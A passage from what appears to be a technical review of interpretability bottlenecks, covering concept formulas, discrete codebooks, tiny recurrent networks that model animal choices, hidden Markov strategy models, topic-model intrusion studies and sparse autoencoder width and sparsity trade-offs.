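| Pendulum position (mean error) | 3.04 | 1.74 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

A single formula is as accurate as the unrestricted network when it uses all 85 animal concepts. When only nine are available, adding a second formula raises accuracy by 23 percentage points. Replacing the single formula with a neural network gave only 74.5% accuracy, so accuracy is limited by having too few concepts rather than by how the predictor combines them.

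With two formulas, the selector is a side channel that carries at most one bit. If two species have the same nine concept values, one formula can favour the first species and the other formula can favour the second, but the concepts still have to narrow 50 species down to one or two.

In the arithmetic task, the image shows two digits and an operator, but the concepts include only the digits, leaving the selector to recognise the operator. Francesco De Santis and colleagues also tested a symbolic version that searches for formulas built from permitted operations. With four formulas, it recovered multiplication, division and addition exactly, and a slightly wrong form of subtraction. Its mean error was 2.85, close to the 2.67 of a model given the true formulas.

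A better formula can also replace several simple ones. The pendulum's position is 8 sin θ + 10, where θ is its angle. A symbolic model with one formula had a mean error of 0.33, less than half the error of five linear formulas. For a smooth function *f* of *n* concepts, each ranging from *a* to *b*, the paper bounds the largest error of *M* linear formulas by

$$C\,\frac{(b-a)^2}{M^{2/n}}\,\lVert f^{(2)}\rVert$$

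where *C* is a constant and the last factor measures how curved *f* is. The bound assumes that the formulas cover regions of equal size. With one concept, doubling the number of formulas divides the bound by four. With ten concepts, the same improvement takes 1,024 times as many formulas. A short list of linear rules is therefore most useful when the true relationship is nearly linear or splits into a few distinct cases.

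Rules that join concepts with "and" were much more fragile. On the bird dataset with all 112 concepts, a model that chose among such rules was at most 0.6% accurate, about the same as guessing among 200 species. One wrong concept makes the whole rule fail, whereas a weighted sum can tolerate a few errors. If an encoder gets each concept right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every concept in a ten-concept rule right 60% of the time, but only 8% of the time for a rule with 50.

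A person can read every formula before anyone uses the model, which is impossible when a network generates a new rule for each input. But each extra formula adds to the reading. In the animal task with nine concepts, going from one formula to two raised the number of symbols from 1,119 to 1,926. The selector is also a black box, so a reader can see which formula the model used but not why. Because its only input is the image, correcting a concept can't change which formula it selects.

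### Codes as symbols that researchers can test

With a finite set of codes, researchers can collect every input that activates a given code and test what those inputs have in common. They can do this without restricting the original model. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) learns a codebook from the hidden states of a frozen language model, and each concept consists of a code and the words assigned to it. The language model's accuracy doesn't change, but the model can still rely on information that the codes leave out.

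Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, applied the same idea to V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting hidden parts of a video in its own latent space. V-JEPA 2 stayed frozen, so its representations could not change to suit the codebook. Liu then compared pairs of action categories that differed in grip, object shape or movement over time. If two videos receive the same code, this implies that they are similar in some respect, which researchers can test statistically.

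The codes differed significantly between categories in all three comparisons, but they carried little information about the category, between 0.036 and 0.117 bits. Liu compares this with the 3 bits that eight codes could carry in theory, although only five of the eight were in use. A more useful comparison is with 1 bit, the most that a choice between two categories can contain. For two equally common categories, 0.117 bits corresponds to a test that is right 70% of the time, and 0.036 bits to one that is right 61% of the time. Liu interprets the results as evidence that actions share most of their representation and differ by degree, which a small codebook records poorly.

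Discrete codes can reflect a word's meaning in context. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), the word "entertainment" in a negative film review received a code with 91% of its words from negative reviews. In a positive review, the same word received a different code, with 97% of its words from positive reviews. These examples are more favourable than the paper's representative results, in which an average of 60% to 76% of a code's words had the same label, still above the random baseline.

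### Why a code is not yet a name

A code's number has no meaning of its own, and vector quantization does not require inputs that share a code to share a feature people would recognise. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in IRIS, an agent whose world model has a codebook of 512 codes. The agent played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, for 714 episodes.

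For each active code, they used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a chosen part of a network. They cut out the highlighted regions and used an image network to measure how similar each code's regions were to one another. For most codes, the regions were barely more alike than random pieces of the game's images. Only a few codes reliably matched something recognisable, such as grass, water, stone or the numbers in the player's inventory.

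The test has weaknesses. Eaton and colleagues had to discard about 90% of the Grad-CAM maps because they were blank. The network that measured similarity was trained on photographs, so it may have missed similarities between simple game graphics. But the researchers also looked at samples of the regions and found no clear theme for most codes.

They suggest that the cause is IRIS's task, which is to rebuild the whole image from a combination of codes. Every vector it quantizes also depends on the entire image. The model can therefore spread grass over several codes, or use one code for parts of several objects, without losing accuracy. Even in text, a code can activate on a different word from the one that explains it. Tamkin and colleagues found a code for fighting that activated on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel".

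Some researchers therefore add training that ties codes to readable content. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* turns written reasoning into images, compresses them into discrete codes, and trains a decoder to turn the codes back into text. A person can then read a sequence of codes by decoding it, even if an individual code has no short name.

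## When the thing being modelled needs only a few variables

Some behaviour depends on so little of the past that a few numbers are enough to predict it as well as possible, so a bottleneck of that size doesn't reduce accuracy. In simple reward tasks, for example, recurrent networks with one to four units predict the choices of monkeys, rats and mice as well as larger networks do. Predicting people's choices in more complicated tasks requires 5 to 20 units.

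### The dimensionality of a behaviour

Bialek (2022), in *On the dimensionality of behavior*, defines dimensionality as the smallest number of features of the past that gives the most informative prediction of the future. A feature is any number computed from the past, such as the average reward over the last ten choices. The most that *d* features can reveal about the future is

$$I_{\text{pred}}(d)=\max_{F_1,\dots,F_d} I(F_1,\dots,F_d;\text{future})$$

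where the maximum covers all smooth ways of computing the features. Without the smoothness condition, a single number could store the whole past in its decimal places. As *d* grows, *I*<sub>pred</sub>(*d*) rises until it equals *I*(past; future), all the information that the past contains about the future, and then levels off. The dimensionality *D* is the value of *d* at which this happens.

The information about the future that the past contains but the features *F* miss is *I*(past; future | *F*). This is the information gap with the past as input and the future as output. It is zero for the right *D* features, so a bottleneck with *D* or more variables need not reduce accuracy. The model still has to learn those features from limited data, and it may overfit with a wider bottleneck.

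Suppose a player chooses between two levers. One pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and they swap roles without warning on 5% of trials. An ideal player needs to track only the probability that the left lever is currently better. This starts at 0.5, and a reward from the left lever raises it to 0.7. The chance of a swap before the next trial then lowers it to 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.68. The player can now forget the reward, because 0.68 contains everything about it that matters later. The player's behaviour is therefore one-dimensional, since it depends on this single probability however long the game lasts.

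The number of variables an experimenter measures does not reliably show how many a model needs. Bialek gives the example of a clamshell, where the only visible behaviour is the opening angle. If the angle follows a simple one-dimensional random process, its correlation with its own past decays at a single exponential rate. One hidden variable can introduce a second rate, so that fast, rough movements are added to slow, smooth ones. If the correlation decays as a power of time, the number of useful features grows without limit as the record gets longer. A finite record may not be enough to distinguish these cases.

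The number of dimensions needed also depends on the surroundings. Greg Stephens, in *Unifying theories in high-dimensional biophysics* (2026), reports that four basic shapes account for most of the variation in the posture of the worm *C. elegans*, but that its movement while foraging takes seven dimensions to describe. Six more appear when its environment contains bacteria, and a suitable mutation removes them.

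### Recurrent networks with one to four units

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is a bottleneck because everything the network remembers must pass through it. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted a separate small network to each animal. On every trial, the network received the animal's previous action, the resulting task state and the reward, and predicted the next action.

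They used gated recurrent units, whose learned gates control how much of the old state a new trial replaces. The *d* units contain the network's entire memory. Long short-term memory networks, another common type, also carry a separate cell state, so counting only their output units would understate the width of the bottleneck.

In the reversal task, animals chose between two options whose reward probabilities swapped from time to time. In the two-stage task, each action usually led to one of two states and occasionally to the other, and the states differed in how often they led to a reward. A harder version also swapped which action usually led to which state.

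For comparison, Ji-An and colleagues implemented more than 30 classical models from psychology and neuroscience. These models also update a few dynamical variables after every trial, such as the estimated value of each option. They have 2 to 10 fixed parameters that determine the updates, whereas networks with one or two units have 40 to 80.

Ji-An and colleagues used nested cross-validation, which keeps the data for fitting, choosing and testing models separate. They cut each animal's record into blocks of about 150 trials and divided the blocks into ten parts. They set one part aside for testing, fitted each network on eight of the others, and used the last to choose settings such as the length of training. They repeated this until each part had served as the test, and scored the models by log loss. Memorising the training trials therefore could not improve a network's score.

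| Task | Subjects | Trials | Best number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys | 15,500 in total | 2 |
| Two-stage | 4 rats | 33,957 in total | 2 (not significantly worse than the best) |
| Two-stage with swapped transitions | 17 mice | 230,237 in total | 4 |
| Reversal learning, three options | 1,010 people | 160 each | 5–20 |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 150 each | 5–20 |
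| Two-stage, six actions | 1,961 people | 200 each | 5–20 |

On these animal data and two more datasets from mice, the best small networks predicted choices better than every classical model and about as well as larger networks, so the narrow bottleneck did not measurably reduce accuracy. Extra units sometimes made predictions worse, probably because there were too few trials to fit them.

Each network with *d* units also beat every classical model with *d* dynamical variables. This comparison measures how much accuracy a simple update rule loses, because both models have the same number of variables but the network has many more parameters for updating them. The result is narrower than the figure of 30 suggests, since the classical models were spread over several tasks and sizes. The reversal task had nine, two with one variable and five with two. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some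 of the improvements were small.

For most individual animals, the network needed one or two units in the simpler tasks and one to four in the hardest. As a check, Ji-An and colleagues simulated agents that followed known classical rules. The best network had as many units as the agent had variables, and it predicted choices as well as the agent's true rule did. Estimates of the number of variables are less certain for real animals. They can be too low if the network misses a variable that changes very slowly, or too high if it needs extra units to represent strongly nonlinear behaviour.

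### Fitting small networks with less data

The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before they outperformed the classical models. Experiments on people rarely collect that many, so Ji-An and colleagues used distillation. They trained a larger "teacher" network on all the subjects together, with a learned description of each subject as an extra input. They then trained a tiny "student" network for each subject to match the teacher's probabilities instead of the subject's choices.

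A probability is more informative than a choice. If an animal picks an option 70% of the time in some situation, estimating that figure with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 84 choices, whereas the teacher outputs its own estimate of the probability on every trial.

For one representative mouse, distillation cut the trials needed to beat the best classical model from 3,000 to 350. This reduction depends on having data from similar subjects, because the teacher model was also trained on data from the other 16 mice, which averaged about 13,500 trials each.

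In the human tasks, students with 5 to 20 units predicted best, and students with 50 did about equally well. This is only weak evidence that 20 units are enough for these tasks, because the teacher had only 20 and a larger student could do little more than copy it. Networks with two to four units still beat the classical models of the same size.

### Reading a one-unit network

The units of these networks have no names, so researchers have to work out their meaning from how they change. With one unit and two options, the hidden state amounts to a preference, which Ji-An and colleagues express as

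$$L=\log\frac{P(A_1)}{P(A_2)}$$

*L* is positive when the network gives option *A*<sub>1</sub> the higher probability. Each trial's change in preference, Δ*L*, is plotted against *L*, with a separate curve for each combination of action and reward. Where a curve crosses zero, that combination leaves the preference unchanged. If the slope there is between −2 and 0, repeating the combination moves nearby preferences towards that point.

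The table shows the curves for two classical rules with invented settings. The model-free rule moves the preference 30% of the way towards 2 after a rewarded *A*<sub>1</sub> and 30% of the way towards 0 after an unrewarded one. The Bayesian rule tracks which option is better, as in the lever example, and sets *L* to 2.4 times the difference between the two probabilities.

| Preference *L* | Chance of choosing *A*<sub>1</sub> | Change after rewarded *A*<sub>1</sub>, model-free | Change after rewarded *A*<sub>1</sub>, Bayesian | Change after unrewarded *A*<sub>1</sub>, model-free | Change after unrewarded *A*<sub>1</sub>, Bayesian |
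|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | +1.20 | +0.60 | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 27% | +0.90 | +0.96 | +0.30 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.60 | +0.86 | 0.00 | −0.86 |
| 1 | 73% | +0.30 | +0.51 | −0.30 | −0.96 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The model-free rule gives straight lines and the Bayesian rule gives curves. An unexpected reward from *A*<sub>1</sub> changes a strong preference for *A*<sub>2</sub> by 1.20 under the model-free rule but only 0.60 under the Bayesian rule, because one reward does little to change a firm belief. After an unrewarded *A*<sub>1</sub>, an indifferent animal stays indifferent under the model-free rule but shifts towards *A*<sub>2</sub> under the Bayesian rule, because the failure of one option is evidence for the other.

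The plot for one monkey looked mostly model-free. Unrewarded trials moved its preference towards indifference, and unexpected rewards changed that preference a lot. But the lines were curved, so the learning rate depended on the current preference. If a curve crosses zero at *L*\*, the effective learning rate at *L* is −Δ*L*/(*L* − *L*\*), which is constant only for a straight line. The monkey also favoured one option after rewards. None of the classical models included these effects.

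In the two-stage task, the plots showed what Ji-An and colleagues call reward-induced indifference. When an action led to its unusual state and the animal got a reward there, the animal's preference moved towards indifference instead of towards either action. Animals that showed this effect more strongly tended to do better at the task (correlation 0.62).

### From two units to a formula

For a network with two units, Ji-An and colleagues draw arrows on a plane to show how each outcome moves the pair of values. In the reversal task, the arrows for one monkey showed that the value of an unrewarded choice drifted towards the value of the other option:

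$$Q_{\text{chosen}}\leftarrow Q_{\text{chosen}}+\alpha_0\,(Q_{\text{other}}-Q_{\text{chosen}})$$

Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.2, the other 0.8, and α<sub>0</sub> is 0.3. If the choice is not rewarded, the chosen option's value rises to 0.38. An ordinary model-free rule with the same rate would lower it to 0.14.

A classical model with this rule predicted choices better than models with conventional forgetting and nearly as well as the two-unit network. This is some of the best evidence that a model can be interpretable with little loss of accuracy. The final model has two variables with plain meanings and a short formula for updating each, though researchers needed the less readable network to find the formula.

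Networks become harder to interpret as they grow. For networks with more than two units, Ji-An and colleagues approximated the changes with linear regressions. They interpreted human choices using networks with three or four units, although networks with 5 to 20 predicted those choices best, so they gave up some accuracy for a model they could interpret.

### Switching between a few strategies

A hidden Markov model, a discrete counterpart to these networks, describes behaviour as switches among a few states that an observer cannot see directly. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied one to the choices of 37 mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen.

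In their model, each state *k* is a strategy with its own list of weights *w<sub>k</sub>*. The probability that the mouse answers "right" is

$$p(\text{right}\,|\,x,k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w_k\cdot x}}$$

where *x* contains the strength and side of the pattern, a constant that allows for bias, the previous choice and the side of the previous pattern. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of moving from each state to every other.

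In the three-state model, most mice had an "engaged" strategy that relied on the pattern and two biased strategies that each favoured one side. One example mouse was right 90% of the time when engaged and about 60% in either biased state. The median mouse spent 69% of its trials engaged. Its engaged periods lasted about 24 trials, and its biased ones about 12 or 13.

The three-state model predicted choices 4.2 percentage points more accurately than a single-strategy model, which averaged 78% accuracy. It was 2.8 points more accurate than the classic "lapse" model, in which a mouse ignores the pattern on random, unconnected trials.

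Ashwood and colleagues kept three states for simplicity and interpretability, although predictions still improved slightly with four and five. A fourth state mostly split the engaged strategy into two versions with slightly different biases, so the model lost little without it. But because they didn't choose three for the best predictions, the model does not show that mice have exactly three strategies.

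In a different task, mice judged how fast a light flashed, and models with three and four states did about equally well. Ashwood and colleagues chose four states, partly because each corresponded to a distinct strategy. The extra strategy was to repeat a choice after a reward. For a task in which people compared moving dots, the researchers focused on a model with two states, which favoured opposite answers.

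The gains can look larger than they are because they compound over trials. For the example mouse, a three-state model improved on a one-state model by 0.13 bits per trial, which made each choice about 9% more probable on average. Over 900 test trials, that makes the full sequence of choices 10<sup>35</sup> times more probable. In the human data, the gain over the lapse model was only 0.013 bits per trial, which made each choice about 1% more probable.

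The three states are also a looser bottleneck than they appear. The pattern and the previous trial can affect the choice without passing through the state. To predict the next choice, the model also has to track the probability of each state, which takes two continuous numbers.

The model was not given response times, yet they differed between engaged and biased periods in all 37 mice. This is independent evidence that the states are meaningful. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* (2024) found similar switching between performance states in auditory and visual tasks. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches* (2025) let recent events influence the switches, and used two engaged and two disengaged states to describe mice in a changing environment.

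Ashwood and colleagues also compared their discrete model with PsyTrack, in which the weights drift gradually instead of jumping. The discrete model predicted better for every mouse. This favours sudden switches over slow drift, but it doesn't show that discrete variables are better than continuous ones in general, because a recurrent network can also change its continuous state abruptly.

### Limiting information instead of units

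Ji-An and colleagues set the number of units in advance. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, instead penalised a recurrent network for carrying excess information from one step to the next. Training with such a penalty removes any variable that doesn't improve the network's predictions enough. For example, if each bit adds 0.01 to the training loss, a two-bit variable must lower the prediction loss by at least 0.02 per trial to be kept. The experimenter then chooses the strength of the penalty instead of the number of units.

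When Miller and colleagues fitted the method to artificial choices generated by known models, it recovered the form of those models. It also produced simple models from rats' choices in a reward task, and these models make testable predictions about the brain.

Later work applies the method to harder problems. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* uses it to look for a small set of independent variables in a complex task with hidden structure. Jain (2025) models behaviour and dopamine signals together, so that each can constrain the interpretation of the other. This could make the variables easier to name, since a variable that must also explain a measured brain signal has fewer possible meanings than one that only predicts choices.

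### A bottleneck compared with the ideal belief

Nobody knows the true variables for animals, but researchers can calculate them for some artificial tasks. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) studied meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many versions of a task so that it learns to adapt to each new one. The ideal agent keeps a belief, meaning the probability of each hidden situation given everything it has seen. This belief contains exactly the information the agent needs to choose actions.

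Kuo and colleagues compared two agents with bottlenecks of the same size. One was a standard agent that learned only from rewards. The other also learned to predict its next observation and reward from the bottleneck, with a penalty on excess information.

To compare a bottleneck with the ideal belief, they trained one small network to convert the agent's state into the belief and another to convert the belief into the agent's state. If the first conversion works, the agent's state contains all the information in the belief, and if the second also works, it contains little else. Testing only the first can be misleading, because even an untrained recurrent network may retain enough of its history to recover the belief from its state.

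The sweep used a game with eleven options and six turns. One of the first ten options pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays little, but the amount reveals which option pays 5. The best strategy is therefore to choose the eleventh option on the first turn and the option that pays 5 on the remaining turns.

Kuo and colleagues varied the bottleneck of the predictive agent from 1 to 32 dimensions. With two or fewer dimensions, the agent earned less reward and its state matched the ideal belief poorly. The match was good above two dimensions and stayed good up to 32, which they attribute to the information penalty keeping irrelevant details out of a wide bottleneck.

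They describe the threshold as the task's complexity, which they put at about 2, but their formal description of the belief has ten probabilities, nine of which can vary freely. The threshold is probably lower because only eleven beliefs occur under the best strategy: complete uncertainty, and certainty about each of the ten options. Eleven points can fit into two or three dimensions. The result supports the idea that accuracy falls only below some minimum width, but it comes from a single task, and the belief's formal size would not have predicted that minimum.

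A narrow bottleneck was also not enough to make the standard agent interpretable. In a simpler game with two options, both agents had eight-unit bottlenecks and earned nearly the best possible reward. But the average squared error in converting the ideal belief into the agent's state was 0.054 for the standard agent and 0.008 for the predictive one. Models with equal accuracy and width can therefore differ greatly in what their variables mean.

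### Better prediction can make models harder to identify

A flexible model may predict behaviour well without showing which mechanism produced it. Ji-An and colleagues simulated both model-free and Bayesian agents, and their small networks could imitate either kind, so a good fit alone isn't evidence for one theory over the other.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how serious this problem can become. They tested 20 image networks, rather than recurrent ones, on 4.5 million trials in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. To predict these choices, they multiplied each network's *p* features by a fitted *p* × *p* matrix and compared the photographs using the transformed features. For a network with 1,000 features, this matrix has a million adjustable weights.

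They then ran a model-recovery test. They used one fitted network to generate artificial choices, with as much randomness as in the human data. They fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch and checked whether the network that had generated them predicted new choices best. They repeated this for every network with 30 random samples of trials.

Guessing would pick the true network 5% of the time. The test did much better, but its success rate levelled off below 80%, even with millions of trials. The errors were systematic, with the test picking some networks too often and others too rarely, so more data would not remove them.

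Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to how much the fitted matrix changes a network's pattern of similarities and how many dimensions the network's features effectively use afterwards. Fitting the matrix improved predictions of human choices but made the networks more alike and so harder to tell apart.

The same difficulty can affect small models of behaviour. When Ashwood and colleagues simulated choices from their discrete model, their comparison correctly favoured it over PsyTrack. When they simulated choices from a model with gradual drift, the discrete model and PsyTrack did about equally well. The comparison could therefore detect sudden switching but not reliably detect drift.

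In addition to comparing predictions, Ji-An and colleagues trained another network to distinguish choices generated by their fitted networks from choices generated by classical models, then applied this classifier to the animals' real choices. This can show that the animals' behaviour resembles one group more than the other, but a mechanism that belongs to neither group could produce the same patterns of choices.

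## Whether fewer factors are easier for people to understand

People read short explanations faster than long ones and recognise more of the concepts in them, but a model with fewer factors isn't always easier to understand. If it has too few, one factor has to stand for several things, and no short name fits it. Models that have many factors available but use only a few at a time do better on most tests.

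### Topics that predict well but mean less

A topic model summarises a collection of documents with a fixed number of topics. Each topic is a list of word probabilities, and each document is a mixture of topics. The topics have no names, so a reader guesses what each one means from its most probable words. Researchers usually compared these models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to the words of documents it was not trained on.

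In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested whether people find the topics that topic models learn meaningful. They trained three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and paid online workers to do two tasks.

In the word-intrusion task, a worker saw a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", for example, most people can identify "apple" as the intruder. The score is the share of workers who find the intruder, and guessing would give 17%. In one topic about politics, 87.5% of workers picked "taxis", one of the topic's own words.

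In the topic-intrusion task, a worker saw the start of a document and four topics. Three were the document's main topics according to the model, and the worker had to pick out the fourth, an intruder with a low share. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the intruder's share to the chosen topic's share, so it is zero when the worker finds the intruder. If the intruder has a share of 1% and the worker picks a topic with 20%, the score is log(0.01/0.20), or −3.0.

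The correlated topic model, which learns which topics tend to occur together, usually predicted new documents best, but workers generally did worst with its topics on both tasks. Across all the models, higher likelihood was associated with lower word-intrusion scores. Likelihood also rose with the number of topics, and Chang and colleagues suggest that finer topics are less useful to people.

This is only moderate evidence that fewer topics are easier to understand, because the trend reflects differences in the kind of model as well as the number of topics. On the topic-intrusion task, the scores of the two simpler models hardly changed between 50 and 150 topics. The word-intrusion task may also be unfair to the correlated model, since an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to spot. The experiment shows more clearly that a model's predictions can improve while its factors become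 less meaningful.

### How many concepts people will read

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the length of an explanation. They recruited 125 people online and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts to distinguish four types of scene, such as bedrooms. The fourth group saw ten example photographs for each type instead.

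Participants in the concept groups marked which concepts were present in a photograph. The computer added up the weights of the marked concepts for each scene type, and participants then guessed which type the model had predicted. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which marking the concepts correctly would lead to the model's prediction. The table's last column shows how often participants' own marks led to that prediction or, for the fourth group, how often participants guessed it.

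| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more concepts, but their marks predicted the model's answer about equally well. They spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept in the shortest list and 1.4 seconds in the longest, which may be why they missed more in the longer lists. The concepts also gave little advantage over example photographs.

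In a second part of the study, participants saw how many of the model's predictions an explanation of each length could reproduce, then chose the length they preferred. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend no more than 32. This limit is closer to the most that people will tolerate than to a number they handle well, since recognition had already dropped by 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts. The participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer explanations.

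The limit applies to the number of concepts a person has to read at once. This can be far smaller than the model's width, as in the mechanistic bottleneck of De Santis and colleagues at an NCC of 5. A short list also has to be correct. In the Clarity study, participants put more trust in models whose concepts matched the photograph.

### When one factor has to stand for two attributes

Suppose a model has to pick out birds that have a red wing, a hooked beak or both. Red wings occur in 25% of birds, hooked beaks in 20% and both in 5%. A model with a width of one can be 100% accurate, because its single yes-or-no factor can be on for exactly the birds it has to pick out.

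This factor is on for 40% of birds. If a researcher names it "red wing", the name is wrong for three-eighths of those birds, because 15% of all birds have only a hooked beak. The name "hooked beak" would be wrong for half of the birds with the factor on. With the name "red wing", a user who sees that a hook-beaked bird has no red wing would switch the factor off, and the model would then give the wrong answer.

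With two factors, both names are correct. The user can switch off "red wing" without affecting the beak, and the rule "red wing or hooked beak" is easy to read. The two-factor model is as accurate as the single-factor model and easier to understand. "Red wing or hooked beak" could also name the single factor, but such a name is impractical when a factor combines ten attributes.

### Few available and few active

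A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that supplied De Santis and colleagues' concepts, tries to avoid merged factors by having thousands of latent factors available while keeping the active count low. For a vector *x* of another network's activations, it computes

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x+b_E),\qquad \hat x=W_D h+b_D$$

Each entry of *h* is the value of one latent factor, and *x̂* is the sum of the active factors' learned directions, each scaled by its factor's value. Training reduces the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² plus a penalty on the size of *h*. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the *k* largest values.

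If the autoencoder is too narrow, it merges features that tend to occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging and trace it to the reconstruction error. In one of their examples, two features are perpendicular directions of length 1. The first occurs alone in 30% of inputs, both occur in 10%, and the second never occurs alone. The autoencoder has a single factor, whose direction lies at an angle θ from the first feature towards the second. If it uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, with no other adjustments, the average squared error is

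$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta+0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

A factor that represents only the first feature has θ = 0 and an error of 0.100. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when θ is about 17 degrees. Training therefore favours a mixture of 0.96 of the first feature and 0.29 of the second. The value of this mixed factor is 0.96 when the first feature occurs alone and 1.25 when both occur. A reader who names the factor after the first feature would mistake the higher value for more of that feature.

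Chanin and colleagues found signs of hedging in autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. They added 64 factors to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how much the old factors changed along the directions of the new ones. Hedging was much more severe in autoencoders with 4,096 factors or fewer than in wider ones, but some remained at 65,536 factors, the largest width they tested.

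Very wide autoencoders have the opposite problem, absorption. A factor for US cities may fail to activate on "Detroit" because a more specific factor activates instead. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 autoencoders and found that absorption generally got worse as width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000. But wider autoencoders also reconstructed activations better and had higher automated interpretability scores.

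To produce these scores, a language model describes a factor from examples, then uses the description to predict which new texts activate the factor. Autoencoders with fewer factors can score better on other measures. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) created pairs of images that differ in one labelled attribute, and found that adding factors can make an autoencoder's response match the changed attribute less well.

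In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built the same kind of sparsity into a language model itself. They trained 35 small transformers on children's stories, varying the number of neurons in each MLP layer and the number that could be active at once. The table gives automated interpretability scores for 100 random neurons from each of four models. Guessing would score 0.5.

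| Model | Neurons available per layer | Limit on active neurons | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ordinary model | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Ordinary model with the same loss as the sparse one | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Ordinary model with the same width as the sparse one | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The model with the fewest neurons had the lowest score. Increasing the width raised the score somewhat, but limiting the number of active neurons raised it much more. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a narrow, ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one, and found that each neuron in the narrow layer mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons.

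The limit on active neurons raised the loss only slightly. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss with

$$L=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

where *M* is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256 and *K* is the number active at once. According to this formula, reducing *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. The models are tiny and their attention layers have no such limit, so the cost could be different in a large model.

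### How few factors should be active

A low active count makes an explanation shorter but leaves out more of what the network computes. Karvonen and colleagues measure this by putting the reconstructed activations back into the language model. If *H* is the model's normal log loss, *H*\* its loss with the reconstruction and *H*<sub>0</sub> its loss with the activations set to zero, the share of loss recovered is

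$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H-H_0}$$

The percentage of loss recovered can make an autoencoder look better than it is. For example, if a language model's loss were 2.4 normally, 2.8 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and 10.4 with zeros in its place, the autoencoder would recover 95% of the loss added by the zeros. But the remaining increase of 0.4 is larger than the difference in loss between the ordinary language models with 410 million and 160 million parameters in Tamkin and colleagues' codebook experiments.

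Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of active factors from 20 to 1,000. Lower counts often improved interpretability scores, while higher counts improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. They suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that many autoencoders have too few active factors. They created artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder that used 11 factors at a time recovered all the features exactly. With 18, some factors were mixtures of features, and with 5, every factor was a mixture.

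Choosing between autoencoders by reconstruction error would favor the one with mixed factors over the correct one. When the active count was 5, the autoencoder with mixed factors had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one the researchers built from the true features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how well a few factors could identify labelled concepts in text. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, performance peaked at around 200 active factors, while many publicly available autoencoders use fewer than 100. This may be consistent with the higher interpretability scores at low counts, because a description can predict when a factor activates even if the direction it adds to the network mixes several features.

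Automated scores agree fairly well with people's. In a user study for *C²R* (2026), a method for training sparse autoencoders, three people repeated the language model's task for 30 factors at five levels of sparsity. The language model's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with theirs, which means that the automated scores account for about 55% of the variation in the human ones. The correlation is the stricter test, because most predictions can match if most of the texts are easy.

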